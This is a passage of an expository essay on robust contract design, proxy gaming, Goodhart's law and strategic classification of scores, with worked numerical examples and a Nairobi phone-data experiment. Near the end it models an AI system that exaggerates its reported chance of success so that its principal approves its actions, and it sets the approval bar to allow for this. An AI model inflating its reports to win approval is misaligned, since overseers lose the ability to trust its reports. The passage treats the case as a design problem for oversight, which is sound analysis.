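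If the principal knows the exact spread of outcomes for each action, through both the average outcome and the average squared outcome, she can also calculate the expected pay under a quadratic contract. In Li and Wang's example, a quadratic contract guarantees the principal 0.6993, compared with 0.62 for the best linear one. It lowers expected pay from 1.58 to 1.50, almost exactly the agent's cost.

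In *Robust Contract Designs*, Yu and Kong (2020) assume that the firm has estimated the parameters of the output distribution, instead of knowing average results, and believes the true values lie inside an ellipsoid, such as a confidence region around the estimates. The contract must make the agent prefer the intended effort at every point in the ellipsoid. For a risk-neutral agent, Yu and Kong find that the best contract is a base payment plus a fixed share of output, and that no other type of contract is robust to this uncertainty. If the agent is risk-averse with a piecewise linear utility function, the best contract is also piecewise linear, with commission rates that rise from one segment to the next.

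The agent may be unsure of the odds as well. In Dumav and Khan (2019), *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, both sides plan for the worst, and the agent knows at least as much as the principal. With a bonus at 100, the manager worries that the profit will never quite reach 100, while the investor has to allow for odds under which she often pays the bonus, so she may risk paying it without getting much effort in return. Under a linear contract, both fear the same odds, because both are worst off when the average profit is lowest. Dumav and Khan show that this makes linear contracts best, even if the principal doesn't know how far the agent's information differs from hers.

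*Distributionally Robust Principal-Agent Problems and Optimality of Contract Menus* (Zhang, 2023) treats the standard and worst-case approaches as special cases of one problem. The principal is uncertain about the agent's type, meaning what he can do and at what cost. She considers a set of possible distributions over types and prepares for the worst of them. If the set contains a single distribution, she maximises her average payoff, as in the standard Bayesian problem. The problem becomes purely worst-case when the set includes, for each type, a distribution that makes that type certain.

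Zhang bounds the shortfall of affine contracts by the sum of two losses. The *adjustability gap* arises even if the principal knows the agent's type, because she must fix the contract before he acts. If the agent turns effort *c* into output *c* + sin *c*, with *c* between 0 and π, she loses 35 per cent of the attainable surplus to this gap. The *information rent* comes from not knowing the type. Suppose a worker either produces 10 at a cost of 1 or produces 20 at a cost of 10. If the principal knew which, she could offer the first type 10 per cent of output and keep 9, or offer the second 50 per cent and keep 10. Since she doesn't, she must offer 50 per cent to be sure the worker produces anything, which guarantees her only 5.

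The information rent can be zero in a pure worst-case problem. Zhang uses this to explain why theorists have found more support for linear contracts there than in the Bayesian setting. For any one type, the principal's payoff often has a single peak as she varies the share. A worst-case problem involves one type at a time, but a Bayesian average adds the payoff curves of different types, and the sum may have several peaks. This explains why the proofs fail in the Bayesian setting, but it doesn't show that linear contracts do badly there.

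### Several tasks at once

Many jobs have several measured outcomes, and the proof that draws a line through the two extremes doesn't work for them. Suppose a charity pays a consultant to apply for two grants, each worth 100 to it. The consultant's effort determines his chances of winning them, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and costs him 50(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). The charity knows all this but doesn't know whether the two funders tend to back the same applicants. There are four possible results, and in general no affine contract pays the same as a given payment rule in all four.

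Zuo (2026) proves in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that linear contracts still give the best guarantee. Suppose the consultant earns a bonus of 80 only if he wins both grants.

Zuo begins with the concave envelope, which here is the most the consultant could expect to earn given his chances of winning each grant. He is most likely to win both grants when the two wins coincide as often as possible, and his chance of winning both then equals the smaller of the two chances. The envelope is therefore 80 times the smaller chance.

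The next step is to find the effort that maximises the envelope minus the cost. Diamond's manager, who can pick the odds for himself, would choose this effort. In the example, it is a 40 per cent chance of winning each grant. Zuo calls it a *self-inducing action* because some affine contract both touches the envelope from above at that point and leads the agent to choose it. This contract pays 40 for each grant, so it pays the same as the bonus if the consultant wins both grants or neither, and 40 more if he wins just one.

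Zuo then constructs odds under which the original bonus has the same effect as the affine contract, which pays 40 per grant. Suppose this effort wins the consultant both grants 40 per cent of the time and neither 60 per cent of the time. Both contracts then pay him 32 on average. This effort is already his best choice under the affine contract, and the bonus never pays more than that contract, so no other effort is better for him under the bonus. He therefore works equally hard under either contract, and the charity keeps 80 − 32 = 48 on average. The affine contract leaves the charity with that average whatever the funders do, so the bonus cannot guarantee more.

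The bonus guarantees nothing. If the funders avoid backing the same applicant whenever they can, the consultant can't earn enough from the bonus to cover his effort, and he gives up.

The proof ends by removing any fixed sum from the affine contract. The cheapest affine contract that induces a given effort and never pays less than zero is linear, and its rate for each task equals the marginal cost of effort on that task. The charity's best rate is 50 for each grant, which raises the consultant's chance of winning each grant to one half and leaves the charity with 50.

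If the charity could direct the consultant's effort and pay him only its cost, it would keep 100. Zuo gives a formula for this ratio. Suppose that doubling all effort multiplies the agent's cost by 2 to the power *k*_c and the principal's benefit by 2 to the power *k*_u, with *k*_c above 1 and *k*_u between 0 and 1. The best linear contract then earns her a fraction

*k*_c^(−*k*_u/(*k*_c − *k*_u))

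of what she could earn by directing the work. With *k*_c = 2 and *k*_u = 0.5, this is about 0.79. With *k*_u = 0.75 it is 0.66, and it approaches the charity's one half as *k*_u approaches 1. The loss arises because a linear contract pays the agent *k*_c times the cost of his effort. When costs are quadratic, half of his pay is surplus over cost, and the principal asks for less effort in order to save on it. Since the ratio compares her with someone who has no incentive problem at all, it overstates what she loses by keeping to linear pay.

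### Several principals, and teams

Sometimes several principals pay the same agent, each for her own reasons. Zuo shows that any set of contracts they offer can be replaced with affine contracts that give each principal at least as good a worst case. The proof applies the same steps to the agent's total pay, then divides the resulting contract among the principals. Limited liability holds only for the total pay, so the agent may use one principal's money to pay another.

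The principals may not settle on these contracts. Zuo proves separately that an equilibrium in linear contracts exists if costs scale as in the formula above and each principal's benefit rises smoothly with diminishing returns. In this equilibrium the principals free ride, since each would like the others to pay for effort that benefits them all. With *k*_c = 2 and *k*_u = 0.5, a single principal induces 63 per cent of the ideal effort, and the principal and agent together get 93 per cent of the attainable surplus. With two principals, the figures fall to 48 and 85 per cent.

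Zuo studies teams in which several agents produce one output together, nothing comes out unless all of them work, and even their best efforts leave the average below the maximum possible output. If even one agent's contract isn't affine, the only *ex-post robust equilibrium* is that nobody works. An ex-post robust equilibrium is a set of efforts from which no agent would want to deviate, whatever the odds. A non-affine contract always fails this test at positive effort, because for some odds the agent could work slightly less without losing expected pay. The test is very demanding, and members of a real team who know roughly what the odds are may still work well under a non-affine contract, even though their effort wouldn't withstand every possible distribution.

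### An error in the averages

All the theorems that start from known averages depend on those averages being right. Zuo allows average outcomes to be a more general function of effort but calls it crucial that the principal knows the function. Suppose research raises the fund's average profit to 48 instead of the assumed 50. With a 40 per cent share, the manager now expects 7.2 after costs if he does the research and 8 if he doesn't. He skips it, and the investor keeps 12 instead of the promised 30, a 60 per cent loss caused by a 4 per cent error in one average.

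The investor can protect herself by paying a little more than the theorem recommends. With a 45 per cent share, the manager does the research as long as it raises the average to at least 46.7, and the investor keeps 27.5 if the average really is 50. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* notes in its discussion of learning that a share slightly above the best one costs the principal only slightly more, while a share slightly below it can lead the agent to make no effort at all.

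Leaving an action off the list hurts the investor in a similar way. If the manager has an unlisted free method that averages 21, the 40 per cent share pays him 8.4 for using it, and the investor keeps 12.6. If she wanted protection against every unlisted method, as Carroll's principal does, she could guarantee herself at most about 20, by offering a tiny share and doing without the research.

Averages may also be much harder to learn than the theory suggests. The investor's records show what the fund earned but not whether the manager did his research. Suppose she could observe his effort, and profits were equally likely to be 0 or 100. Their standard deviation would be 50, so she would need 625 independent years of data to estimate the average with a standard error of 2, the size of the error that ruined her guarantee.

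## Does the guarantee survive when the measured outcome is only a proxy?

Carroll's guarantee fails if the agent can raise the measure without producing anything of value, because his model assumes that the output that sets the agent's pay is also what the principal wants. The principal can recover part of the guarantee if she knows how far the measure can depart from the value, or how much it costs the agent to fake the measure.

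In the orchard example, the owner paid the grower a share of the sale price. Suppose the fruit now goes into cold storage and sells months later, after the grower has left, so the owner has to base his pay on a valuer's estimate at harvest. The estimate, in thousands of pounds, ranges from 0 to 100. The careful method still costs the grower 25 and reliably produces a crop that the valuer prices at 100 and that later sells for that amount. But the grower may also know a free treatment that makes fruit look perfect at harvest and then rot in storage. With a half share, he would earn 50 from the treatment, compared with 25 from the careful method after his costs. The owner would have paid 50 for a worthless crop.

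### Where the proof needs the measure to be the value

The grower can still use the careful method, so his minimum payoff still holds. Carroll turns it into a minimum for the principal by using the fixed ratio between what she keeps and what she pays, which is one to one under a half share. But if she values *v* and pays a share of a proxy *m*, her payoff is *v* − α*m*, and she can no longer infer anything about what she kept from what she paid. Nonlinear rules have the same weakness. For them, Carroll replaces the fixed ratio with an inequality between output and pay that holds at every possible output, and the whole guarantee depends on that inequality.

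If nothing limits the gap between estimate and value, no other payment rule helps. The grower may have a free way to earn the rule's highest payment with fruit worth nothing, so any rule that ever pays can lose money. The owner's best guarantee is therefore zero, which she gets by paying nothing.

### A minimum value for each measured unit

The simplest repair is to assume a limit on the gap. The calculation is this text's own, though its steps follow Carroll's. Suppose that every method open to the grower, known or unknown, gives the owner on average at least θ of value per unit of the estimate. (This θ is a ratio and has nothing to do with the angle in the multitask model.) If the known method has an average estimate of *M* and costs *c*, the grower won't settle for less than α*M* − *c*, so the average estimate is at least *M* − *c*/α. On each unit the owner gains at least θ and pays α.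 As long as α is below θ, she is therefore sure of at least

(θ − α)(*M* − *c*/α).

The best share is √(θ*c*/*M*), and the guarantee is then (√(θ*M*) − √*c*)². With θ = 1, these are Carroll's formulas. For the careful method, with *M* = 100 and *c* = 25, they give the following:

| Minimum value per unit (θ) | Best share | Guarantee | Guarantee if the share stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
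| 0.81 | 0.45 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.4 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.49 | 0.35 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.36 | 0.3 | 1 | −14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −25 |

The guarantee falls much faster than θ. If θ is 0.64, meaning each unit may be worth only 0.64, the owner loses almost two thirds of her guarantee. If θ is 0.25 or less, she has no guarantee, because to make the careful method worthwhile for the grower she must pay at least as much per unit as the unit is sure to be worth.

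The last column turns negative because the owner's worst case changes. When the share she pays is below θ, she gains on every unit, so her worst case is a low estimate. When the share is above θ, she may lose on every unit, and the worst case becomes a high estimate. For example, if θ is 0.4, a free treatment could raise the estimate to 100 and the value to only 40. Under a half share, she would pay 50 and lose 10. Her loss is limited to 10 only because the estimate cannot exceed 100.

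No rule based on the estimate has a better guarantee than the best share. The owner can value each unit of the estimate at only θ and apply Carroll's theorem to the discounted estimate.

A poor proxy also strengthens the case for designing the contract around low-cost methods. When θ is 0.25, the lazy method from Carroll's setting, with an output of 49 and a cost of 1, still supports a guarantee of 6.25 at a share of about 7 per cent, while the careful method no longer supports any guarantee.

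The result also depends on the form of the limit. If tricks can add at most 10 to the estimate, however large the crop, the best share for the careful method stays at one half and the guarantee falls from 25 to 15.

A principal probably could not learn θ from past results. In the Chicago classes that Jacob and Levitt most suspected of cheating, 12.6 of the 28.8 points gained in reading remained on the retest, a ratio of 0.44. But that is an average over many classes, and a teacher who filled in the answers herself could have added points without any learning. The guarantee requires a ratio that holds for the worst trick available, including tricks nobody has tried yet. Such a limit is more likely to come from how the measure works, or from someone else's promise to honour it.

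### Models that separate value from the measure

One of Carroll's extensions covers contracts based on several observed variables, such as the crop's sale price and how often the grower sprayed. Extra variables help if they carry information about the least the grower could have spent to produce a given crop. The best contract is then a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of all the observed variables. But output is always one of those variables, so the owner can still base pay on the sale price itself.

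Walton and Carroll come closer in their discussion of when linear contracts are necessary. A supplier can make several goods, and the contract sets a payment for each. The principal's value for each good is specified separately and doesn't affect how the supplier responds. The best contract pays in proportion to that value, whatever the physical units. *Distributionally Robust Principal Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts* (Zhang, 2023) similarly lets the principal's benefit be any known function of observed output. Affine contracts are then best if the surplus is a convex function and one type of agent is both the least productive and the least efficient. In both models, anyone who sees the outcome can work out its value. The orchard owner can't, because one crop may sell for 100 and another with the same estimate for nothing.

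The owner can still use Walton and Carroll's idea if she treats each estimate as the lowest value it could represent. Suppose a wholesaler has promised to buy the first 50 of the crop's estimated value at the valuer's price, whatever its condition, but anything above 50 may turn out to be worthless. The owner knows of a method that reliably produces an estimate of 50 and costs the grower 8. If she pays the grower a share of the whole estimate, she can guarantee herself only about 4.7, because the grower might gamble on a free treatment that produces an estimate of either 100 or zero. If she instead pays 40 per cent of the estimate up to 50 and nothing above that, her guarantee is 18, the same as if every estimate were exact.

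None of these models allows for uncertainty about both what the agent can do and what a given outcome is worth. The literature on robust contracts is large, however, so such a model may well exist.

### When the principal knows the average effect of gaming

The results for known averages hold up much better when the measure is only a proxy. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* states the basic theorem for a principal who knows her reward from every outcome, so measure and value coincide there too. But the proof doesn't depend on their coinciding. If only the lowest and highest levels of the measure can occur, the agent chooses the same action under a payment rule as under the straight line that replaces it. The principal therefore gets the same value under both, whether or not the measure reflects that value.

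Linear contracts still give the best guarantee in Zuo's multitask model, where the principal's benefit depends on the agent's effort but the pay depends on the signals. A task can therefore affect the benefit a lot and the pay only a little, or the reverse.

In return, the principal has to know how every action, including gaming, affects the signals on average. In the repair firm example, each unit of double booking added *k* = 2 to the ticket count, and the best linear contract under limited liability paid a bonus rate of 0.1 and left the housing association with 0.05. If *k* is really 3, the same contract leaves the association with nothing, and if *k* is 4, the association loses 0.07. The theorem does not protect the association against a trick it left off its list.

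### When faking the result costs something

Most tricks are possible but costly. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study two people who share risk. One has a fixed income and doesn't mind risk. The other, perhaps a farmer, has a variable income and dislikes risk. Both can see the farmer's income, but he can falsify it at a cost.

Under full insurance, the farmer would hand over every extra pound in a good year, so he would hide income whenever hiding a pound cost him less than a pound. Lacker and Weinberg find that, for a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that induces no falsification keeps the farmer's payment constant at low incomes. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a pound for each extra pound of income. They also find that the best contract overall may allow some falsification, though none at the highest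 incomes. The repair firm's best bonus likewise allowed some double booking.

Later theorists have applied the same idea to firms that pad their costs, workers who fake evidence of their performance and candidates who tamper with a test. Alistair Munro (2014) cites *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* in a theory of how members of a household hide income from each other.

A calculation like the one for θ shows that a known cost of faking can also restore Carroll's guarantee. Suppose each unit of padding costs the grower at least 0.4, and padding is always optional. With a 40 per cent share he gains nothing by padding, so the estimate equals the value and the owner has Carroll's full guarantee of 22.5 for that share. With a 41 per cent share he can gain a little on every unit he pads. He might then take a free crop worth 37.5, spend 25 on making it look like 100 and collect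 41, which leaves the owner with a loss of 3.5.

The guarantee drops this sharply because every unit of padding costs the same. If each unit cost more than the last, as in the multitask model, a slightly higher share would lead to only slightly more padding.

Bond and Gomes find that small changes in the underlying conditions can make an agent's effort collapse under the best contract. Their agent could be a manager who oversees several projects, which may compete for his effort or support one another. His payoff, as a function of his effort, first curves upwards and then downwards, so he may prefer either no effort or a lot of effort to anything in between. A principal who pays just enough to make the high effort worthwhile has no margin for error, like the fund investor whose 40 per cent share exactly covered the cost of research. Bond and Gomes also find that effort is too concentrated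 across tasks, which leads to too little risk-taking.

### Estimating what measured effort is worth

A principal who doesn't know how pay affects effort and value can try to find out from data. *Robust Contracts*, a set of slides by Antic and Georgiadis, describes a simple method for a firm that earns a fixed margin on each unit sold and pays the agent a piece rate. The firm tries two rates and estimates the elasticity, the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent rise in the rate. The best rate is then the margin times elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity). An estimate of about 1.2 for Uber implies a best rate of roughly 55 per cent of the margin. If the measure is a proxy, the assumption of a fixed margin is doubtful, because units added by gaming may earn the firm nothing.

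*Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) assumes much less about the agent. The principal has seen how he responded to a few contracts but knows neither his other actions nor what any of them cost. The contract with the best worst case is a mixture of the contracts she has already tried and one that gives the agent the entire outcome. If she has tried only one contract, she can do no better than keep it. Giving the agent the entire outcome makes sense when the outcome is profit, but if it is a count that he can pad, that contract rewards padding more than any smaller share would.

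*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo 2024, AISTATS 2026) uses a different method to estimate how much effort on each task is worth to the principal, who sees a noisy signal of effort on each task and her own total benefit. An ordinary regression of benefit on the signals gives the wrong answer because the signals contain noise. With one task, and as much variance in the noise as in the effort, it would estimate only half the true worth.

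Zuo's solution is to use the contract as an *instrument*, a variable that shifts effort but is unrelated to the noise. Suppose a firm raises its piece rate, and the average signal goes up by 10 and the average benefit by 30. A unit of effort is then worth 3, since the noise averages out at both rates. With several tasks, the estimate is

worth of each task = (*B*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*Y*,

where each row of *B* holds the rates in one contract, and *X* and *Y* hold the signals and benefits that followed.

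To set the pay, the principal would normally need to know the agent's costs as well as what effort is worth. Zuo avoids this requirement by assuming, as in his work on known averages, that costs scale with effort raised to a known power *k*_c. The best linear contract then pays each task's worth divided by *k*_c, which is half its worth if costs are quadratic. Agents with very different abilities should all get the same rates. Zuo compares this with the uniform terms in franchising and on YouTube, which pays creators 55 per cent of advertising revenue.

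Zuo's method learns partly by deliberate experiment. With *d* tasks and *T* contracts, it tries out different rates in *d*√*T* of the contracts, or 200 out of 10,000 for two tasks. Its total loss, measured by squared distance from the best contract, grows roughly in proportion to *d*√*T*, and no method can do substantially better in general. The principal doesn't need to experiment if she has two independent signals of the same effort, such as two sittings of an exam, and the agents' talents vary enough. She can then use one signal as the instrument for the other, and her loss grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *T*. But the errors in the two signals must be unrelated, and they may not be if a grower who can fool one valuer can also fool a second.

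Zuo assumes that each signal equals effort on average and leaves biased signals to later work. In the repair firm example, the bias happens to do no harm. Each extra ticket that a higher bonus brings is worth 0.2 to the association, and half of that is the best rate under limited liability. The estimate accounts for double booking because the firm was already doing it while the association collected its data, but it would not account for a trick the firm discovered a year later.

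## How should a score be built when people can change what it measures?

A score that decides who gets a loan, a university place or a benefit should usually give things people can change less weight than past data suggest. Its designer also has to keep that weight low when newer data seem to justify raising it. These scores differ from the contracts discussed so far because the decision is itself the reward. A lender looks at savings balances only to predict who will repay, so gaming harms it mainly by making applicants harder to tell apart.

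Suppose a university wants to award larger scholarships to students with more aptitude. Last year's students sat a test with nothing at stake, and the university then assessed their aptitude thoroughly. It found that the best prediction of the right award was £1,000 plus £100 per test point. This year it uses that formula to set the awards. Students can buy coaching that raises their scores but not their aptitude, and adding *a* points costs £25 × *a*². Each point is worth £100 to them, so they all buy 2 points, and every award is £200 too high.

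The new rule gave students a reason to buy coaching, which last year's students did not have. It therefore changed the behaviour that had produced the old data, as in the Lucas critique.

### Allowing for gaming in advance

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out how large this bias is and how to remove it. (The second author is the Charles Goodhart of Goodhart's law.) In their model, a statistician fits a formula to clean data and publishes it. Later applicants then change their features, the measured facts that enter the formula, at a known cost. If changing a feature by *a* costs ½*ca*² and the formula gives that feature a slope of β, applicants change it by β/*c*. This inflates the prediction by β²/*c* and costs each applicant half that amount. With several features that are equally costly to change,

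bias = sum of squared slopes ÷ *c*.

For the scholarship, *c* is 50, so the bias is 100² ÷ 50 = £200, and each student spends £100 on coaching. A slope of £200 a point would quadruple both figures.

Statisticians already limit slopes to keep a formula from fitting the noise in old data. Ridge regression caps the sum of the squared slopes, and lasso caps the sum of their absolute values. A ridge cap of *t* therefore also limits the bias to *t*/*c*. A lasso cap limits the bias when changing a feature by up to one unit takes almost no effort and changing it further takes prohibitive effort. Applicants then change each feature with a nonzero slope by one unit, so the bias equals the sum of the absolute slopes. A tighter cap is a crude remedy, though, because it also discards some of the real information in the old data.

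Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing the cap, won't reveal the problem either. The statistician holds back part of the old data and checks how well the formula predicts it. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this does not detect the bias. The students she held back also had no reason to buy coaching.

If the university knows the cost of coaching, it can correct the formula exactly. It keeps the slope at £100 a point and cuts the fixed sum from £1,000 to £800. A student who would honestly score 30 buys 2 points and receives £800 + £3,200 = £4,000, which is the right award. If coaching instead raises scores by a percentage, good students gain more points from it, and the university has to cut the slope. Suppose raising a score of *x* by a fraction *s* costs £160 × *s*²*x*. If the university offers £80 a point, students raise their scores by 25 per cent, so it pays the intended £100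 for each honest point.

Hennessy and Goodhart derive both corrections from one fitting procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how the people in the old data would have changed their features in response. She then measures the formula's error on the altered data and chooses the formula with the smallest error.

The corrected awards are right, but every student still spends £100 on coaching that gives no one an advantage. A student who stopped would save that £100 but lose £200 of her award. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores this waste, and Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted it would choose a tighter ridge cap. Averaging different formulas also reduces the waste. Suppose the university has two equally good formulas, one paying £100 per test point and the other £100 per interview point, and coaching costs the same for both. The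 average of the two pays £50 for each kind of point, and spending on coaching falls from £100 to £50 per student.

### When some people are better at gaming

The correction to the fixed sum works if everyone buys the same amount of coaching, but in practice some students have excellent tutors and others have none. A high score may then reflect aptitude or coaching, and changing the fixed sum can't separate the two.

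Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this case. Each student has a natural score η, which the university wants the award to match, and a gaming ability γ. If the award rises by β for each point, the student's actual score is

*x* = η + *m*βγ,

where *m* is how easy the test is to game. In their numerical example, *m* is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 each. The university's loss is the average squared gap between the award and η. If it sets the fixed sum so that awards are right on average, the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from paying too little attention to real differences between students, and the second from rewarding differences in coaching.

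The loss can also be split into the part that remains even if the university makes the best use of the scores it receives, and the part that comes from using them badly:

| Rule | Weight (β) | Loss from uninformative scores | Loss from poor use of scores | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same award for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fixed commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Refitted until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
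| Fitted to old data | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rule fitted to old data does no better than giving everyone the same award. If the university keeps refitting the formula to the new scores, the weight drops from 1 to 0.5, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.61 and settles at 0.68. At this fixed point, the university makes the best possible use of the scores it gets.

The university can still do better by cutting the weight to 0.59. The weight at the fixed point is the best one for the scores it produces, so a small cut from there hardly affects how well the university uses those scores. But even a small cut reduces coaching, which makes the scores more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between aptitude and gaming ability.

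The university has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though a regression on the new scores, after students have responded to that weight, gives 0.74. Competing lenders may be unable to show the same restraint, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that the fixed point may describe a competitive market, where a better outcome would require government intervention or collusion.

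These results depend on differences in gaming ability. If γ were the same for everyone, scores would reveal aptitude perfectly at any weight. If weak candidates game the most, gaming narrows the gap between them and strong candidates, and the best weight can be above 1 when there is little gaming. The case for a flatter rule can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability, as a firm might if the ability to boost one project's output carries over to the next.

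Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends the analysis to several features. Under certain conditions, the best committed rule again responds less to every feature than the fixed point does. Ball mainly studies an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that chooses the weights in a score but can't control how lenders use it. As Hennessy and Goodhart describe his result, the designer underweights some features to deter gaming and overweights others so that the score stays correct on average.

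### Retraining may never settle

Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *performative prediction* for any setting where using a prediction rule changes the data, whether or not people are gaming it. They distinguish a stable rule, which is the best response to the data it produces, from an optimal rule, which has the smallest error after people have reacted. In the scholarship example, the stable rule uses a weight of 0.68 and the optimal rule uses 0.59.

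Retraining leads to a stable rule if the data change only slightly when the rule changes, but it may not otherwise. If the standard deviation of gaming ability is 3 instead of 1, the university's refitted weight ends up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.87. At 0.87 the loss is 5.2, more than five times the loss from giving everyone the same award.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate an even worse case, in which the most informative of three features is also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on the old data but about 4,200 once people respond. With repeated retraining, the error swings between roughly 1,500 and 4,200, although each new formula fits its own training data well. A rule that allows for the response in advance has an error of about 7 both before and after people respond. The researchers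 chose these numbers to show how much damage gaming can do, so they aren't typical.

### An experiment with phone users in Nairobi

Many lenders in Kenya set credit limits by analysing how applicants use their phones, and some applicants try to game the analysis. According to a 2015 press report, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders but paid cash rewards instead of making loans, and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. Participants earned 100 shillings, about $1, for each week in which they uploaded their data, plus any winnings from a weekly challenge.

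In some weeks, nothing depended on how people used their phones. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, for example, 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and used people's responses to estimate what each behaviour cost to change. Making calls was about 14 times as costly to change as sending texts, and people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as people at the 10th.

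In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. It randomly assigned each participant either a standard lasso rule or one adjusted for gaming, and either showed them the formula or told them only the aim. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted 0.40 shillings for each text sent. The adjusted rule deducted only 0.11 because texting is easy to change. It also left out incoming texts and counted evening texts instead.

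The researchers measured how far each payment was from the one that the person's actual characteristics called for. This table gives the typical error over all the challenges, which covered other traits as well as income:

| | Standard rule | Rule that allowed for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. Replacing a hidden standard formula with a published one that accounts for gaming would raise error by only 9 per cent.

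The advantage is fairly clear when the researchers combine all the challenges, but for income alone it is $0.19, which could easily be chance. The model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when people were shown the formula, and the actual error was much smaller. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income to begin with, so paying everyone the same amount for that challenge might have been almost as accurate.

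### When the designer doesn't know the costs

Few lenders could spend months paying people to game their scores. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) ask whether a survey could replace the experiment. They used answers to hypothetical questions to infer how costly each behaviour is to change, but these estimates missed most of the differences between behaviours. Calls seemed only 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, compared with 14 times in the experiment.

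A rule that used these poor estimates to predict income would still achieve about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs make possible when the formula is public. A similar rule for predicting intelligence would bring no improvement. Both results are forecasts from the experimental model, because the researchers didn't try the survey-based rules on participants.

An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), simulates a designer who misjudges the costs of gaming. She assumes they are twice their true size and overlooks that changing one behaviour can affect the cost of changing another. Her squared error is 10.8, compared with 1.9 if she knows the true costs and almost 4,000 for an ordinary regression. Two rounds of retraining reduce her error to 2.5. Even a rough allowance for gaming may therefore be a much better starting point for retraining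 than none.

Distributionally robust versions of performative prediction allow for this uncertainty by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss over a range of possible responses. Suppose the university expects gaming ability to have a standard deviation of 1 but thinks it could be as high as 1.5. The loss grows with the standard deviation, so the university plans for 1.5 and reduces the weight from 0.59 to 0.49. This lowers its loss from 0.44 to 0.39 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but raises it from 0.29 to 0.32 if the standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation has no upper limit, the university minimizes its worst-case loss by ignoring the test.

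The effort needed to raise a score can also change after the designer has measured it, for example because applicants now have AI systems to advise them. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the theoretical best response. In most of its settings, following the models' advice raised applicants' scores about as much as the best response did, even though the models didn't know the exact scoring formula. They sometimes recommended effort that wasn't worthwhile. If such advice mainly helps people who were bad at gaming, it could reduce the differences in gaming ability and make scores more informative, but it could do the opposite if only some applicants use it.

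### Raising the bar for a yes-or-no decision

Many scores are used to make a yes-or-no decision, a case Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied in *Strategic Classification* (2016). Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose honest score would be at least 60. A place is worth £500 to an applicant and each extra point costs £50, so applicants will pay for up to 10 points. With a pass mark of 60, everyone with an honest score of at least 50 will get in. If the college raises the pass mark to 70, only those with an honest score of at least 60 will get in, as the college wanted. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) observes that in a setting like this a designer can gain only by making the test harder than the true standard.

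The right adjustment can be hard to compute when a score uses many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also found an efficient method that works under certain assumptions about how difficult it is for people to change their features.

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) derive a similar higher bar for applicants who report their own chance of success and are penalized for inaccuracy. One of their applications is an AI system that asks for permission to act. Suppose the expected penalty for exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, and approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. Applicants will then exaggerate by up to 0.2 to win approval. A principal who wants to approve everyone with at least a 0.6 chance should therefore approve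 reports of 0.8 or more.

She needs to know how much applicants value approval relative to the penalty, but not how common each chance of success is among them. If approval is really worth 0.09, they will exaggerate by up to 0.3, and those with only a 0.5 chance of success will also be approved.

### Who pays for the higher bar?

A higher pass mark can put a heavy burden on people who were already qualified. At a pass mark of 70, an applicant with an honest score of 60 has to spend £500 to win a place worth £500. Differences in cost make this worse. An applicant who pays only £25 a point can get in with an honest score of 50, while one who pays £100 a point needs at least 65. The college then turns away some qualified people because they can't afford coaching and admits unqualified people who can. Lily Hu and colleagues (2019), among others, have studied the inequality that such differences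 create.

Flattening a score meets this objection better than raising a bar does. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if two students are equally able but one is a standard deviation worse at gaming, that student's award is smaller by β². This gap is 1 under the rule fitted to old data and 0.35 under the best committed rule, and spending on gaming falls in the same proportion.

This benefit is a by-product, because Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer cares only about accuracy, not about what applicants spend. The two aims can conflict. If able students also tend to have better coaching, with a correlation of 0.5, a high score is stronger evidence of aptitude and the university's loss falls by half. The best weight rises slightly, to 0.61, and an able student without a tutor does a little worse than before. To protect her, a university has to count the burden that gaming puts on applicants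 when it chooses the weights. Björkegren and colleagues add this burden to the error that their method minimises. For yes-or-no decisions, Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg (2019) argue that partly random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of gaming.

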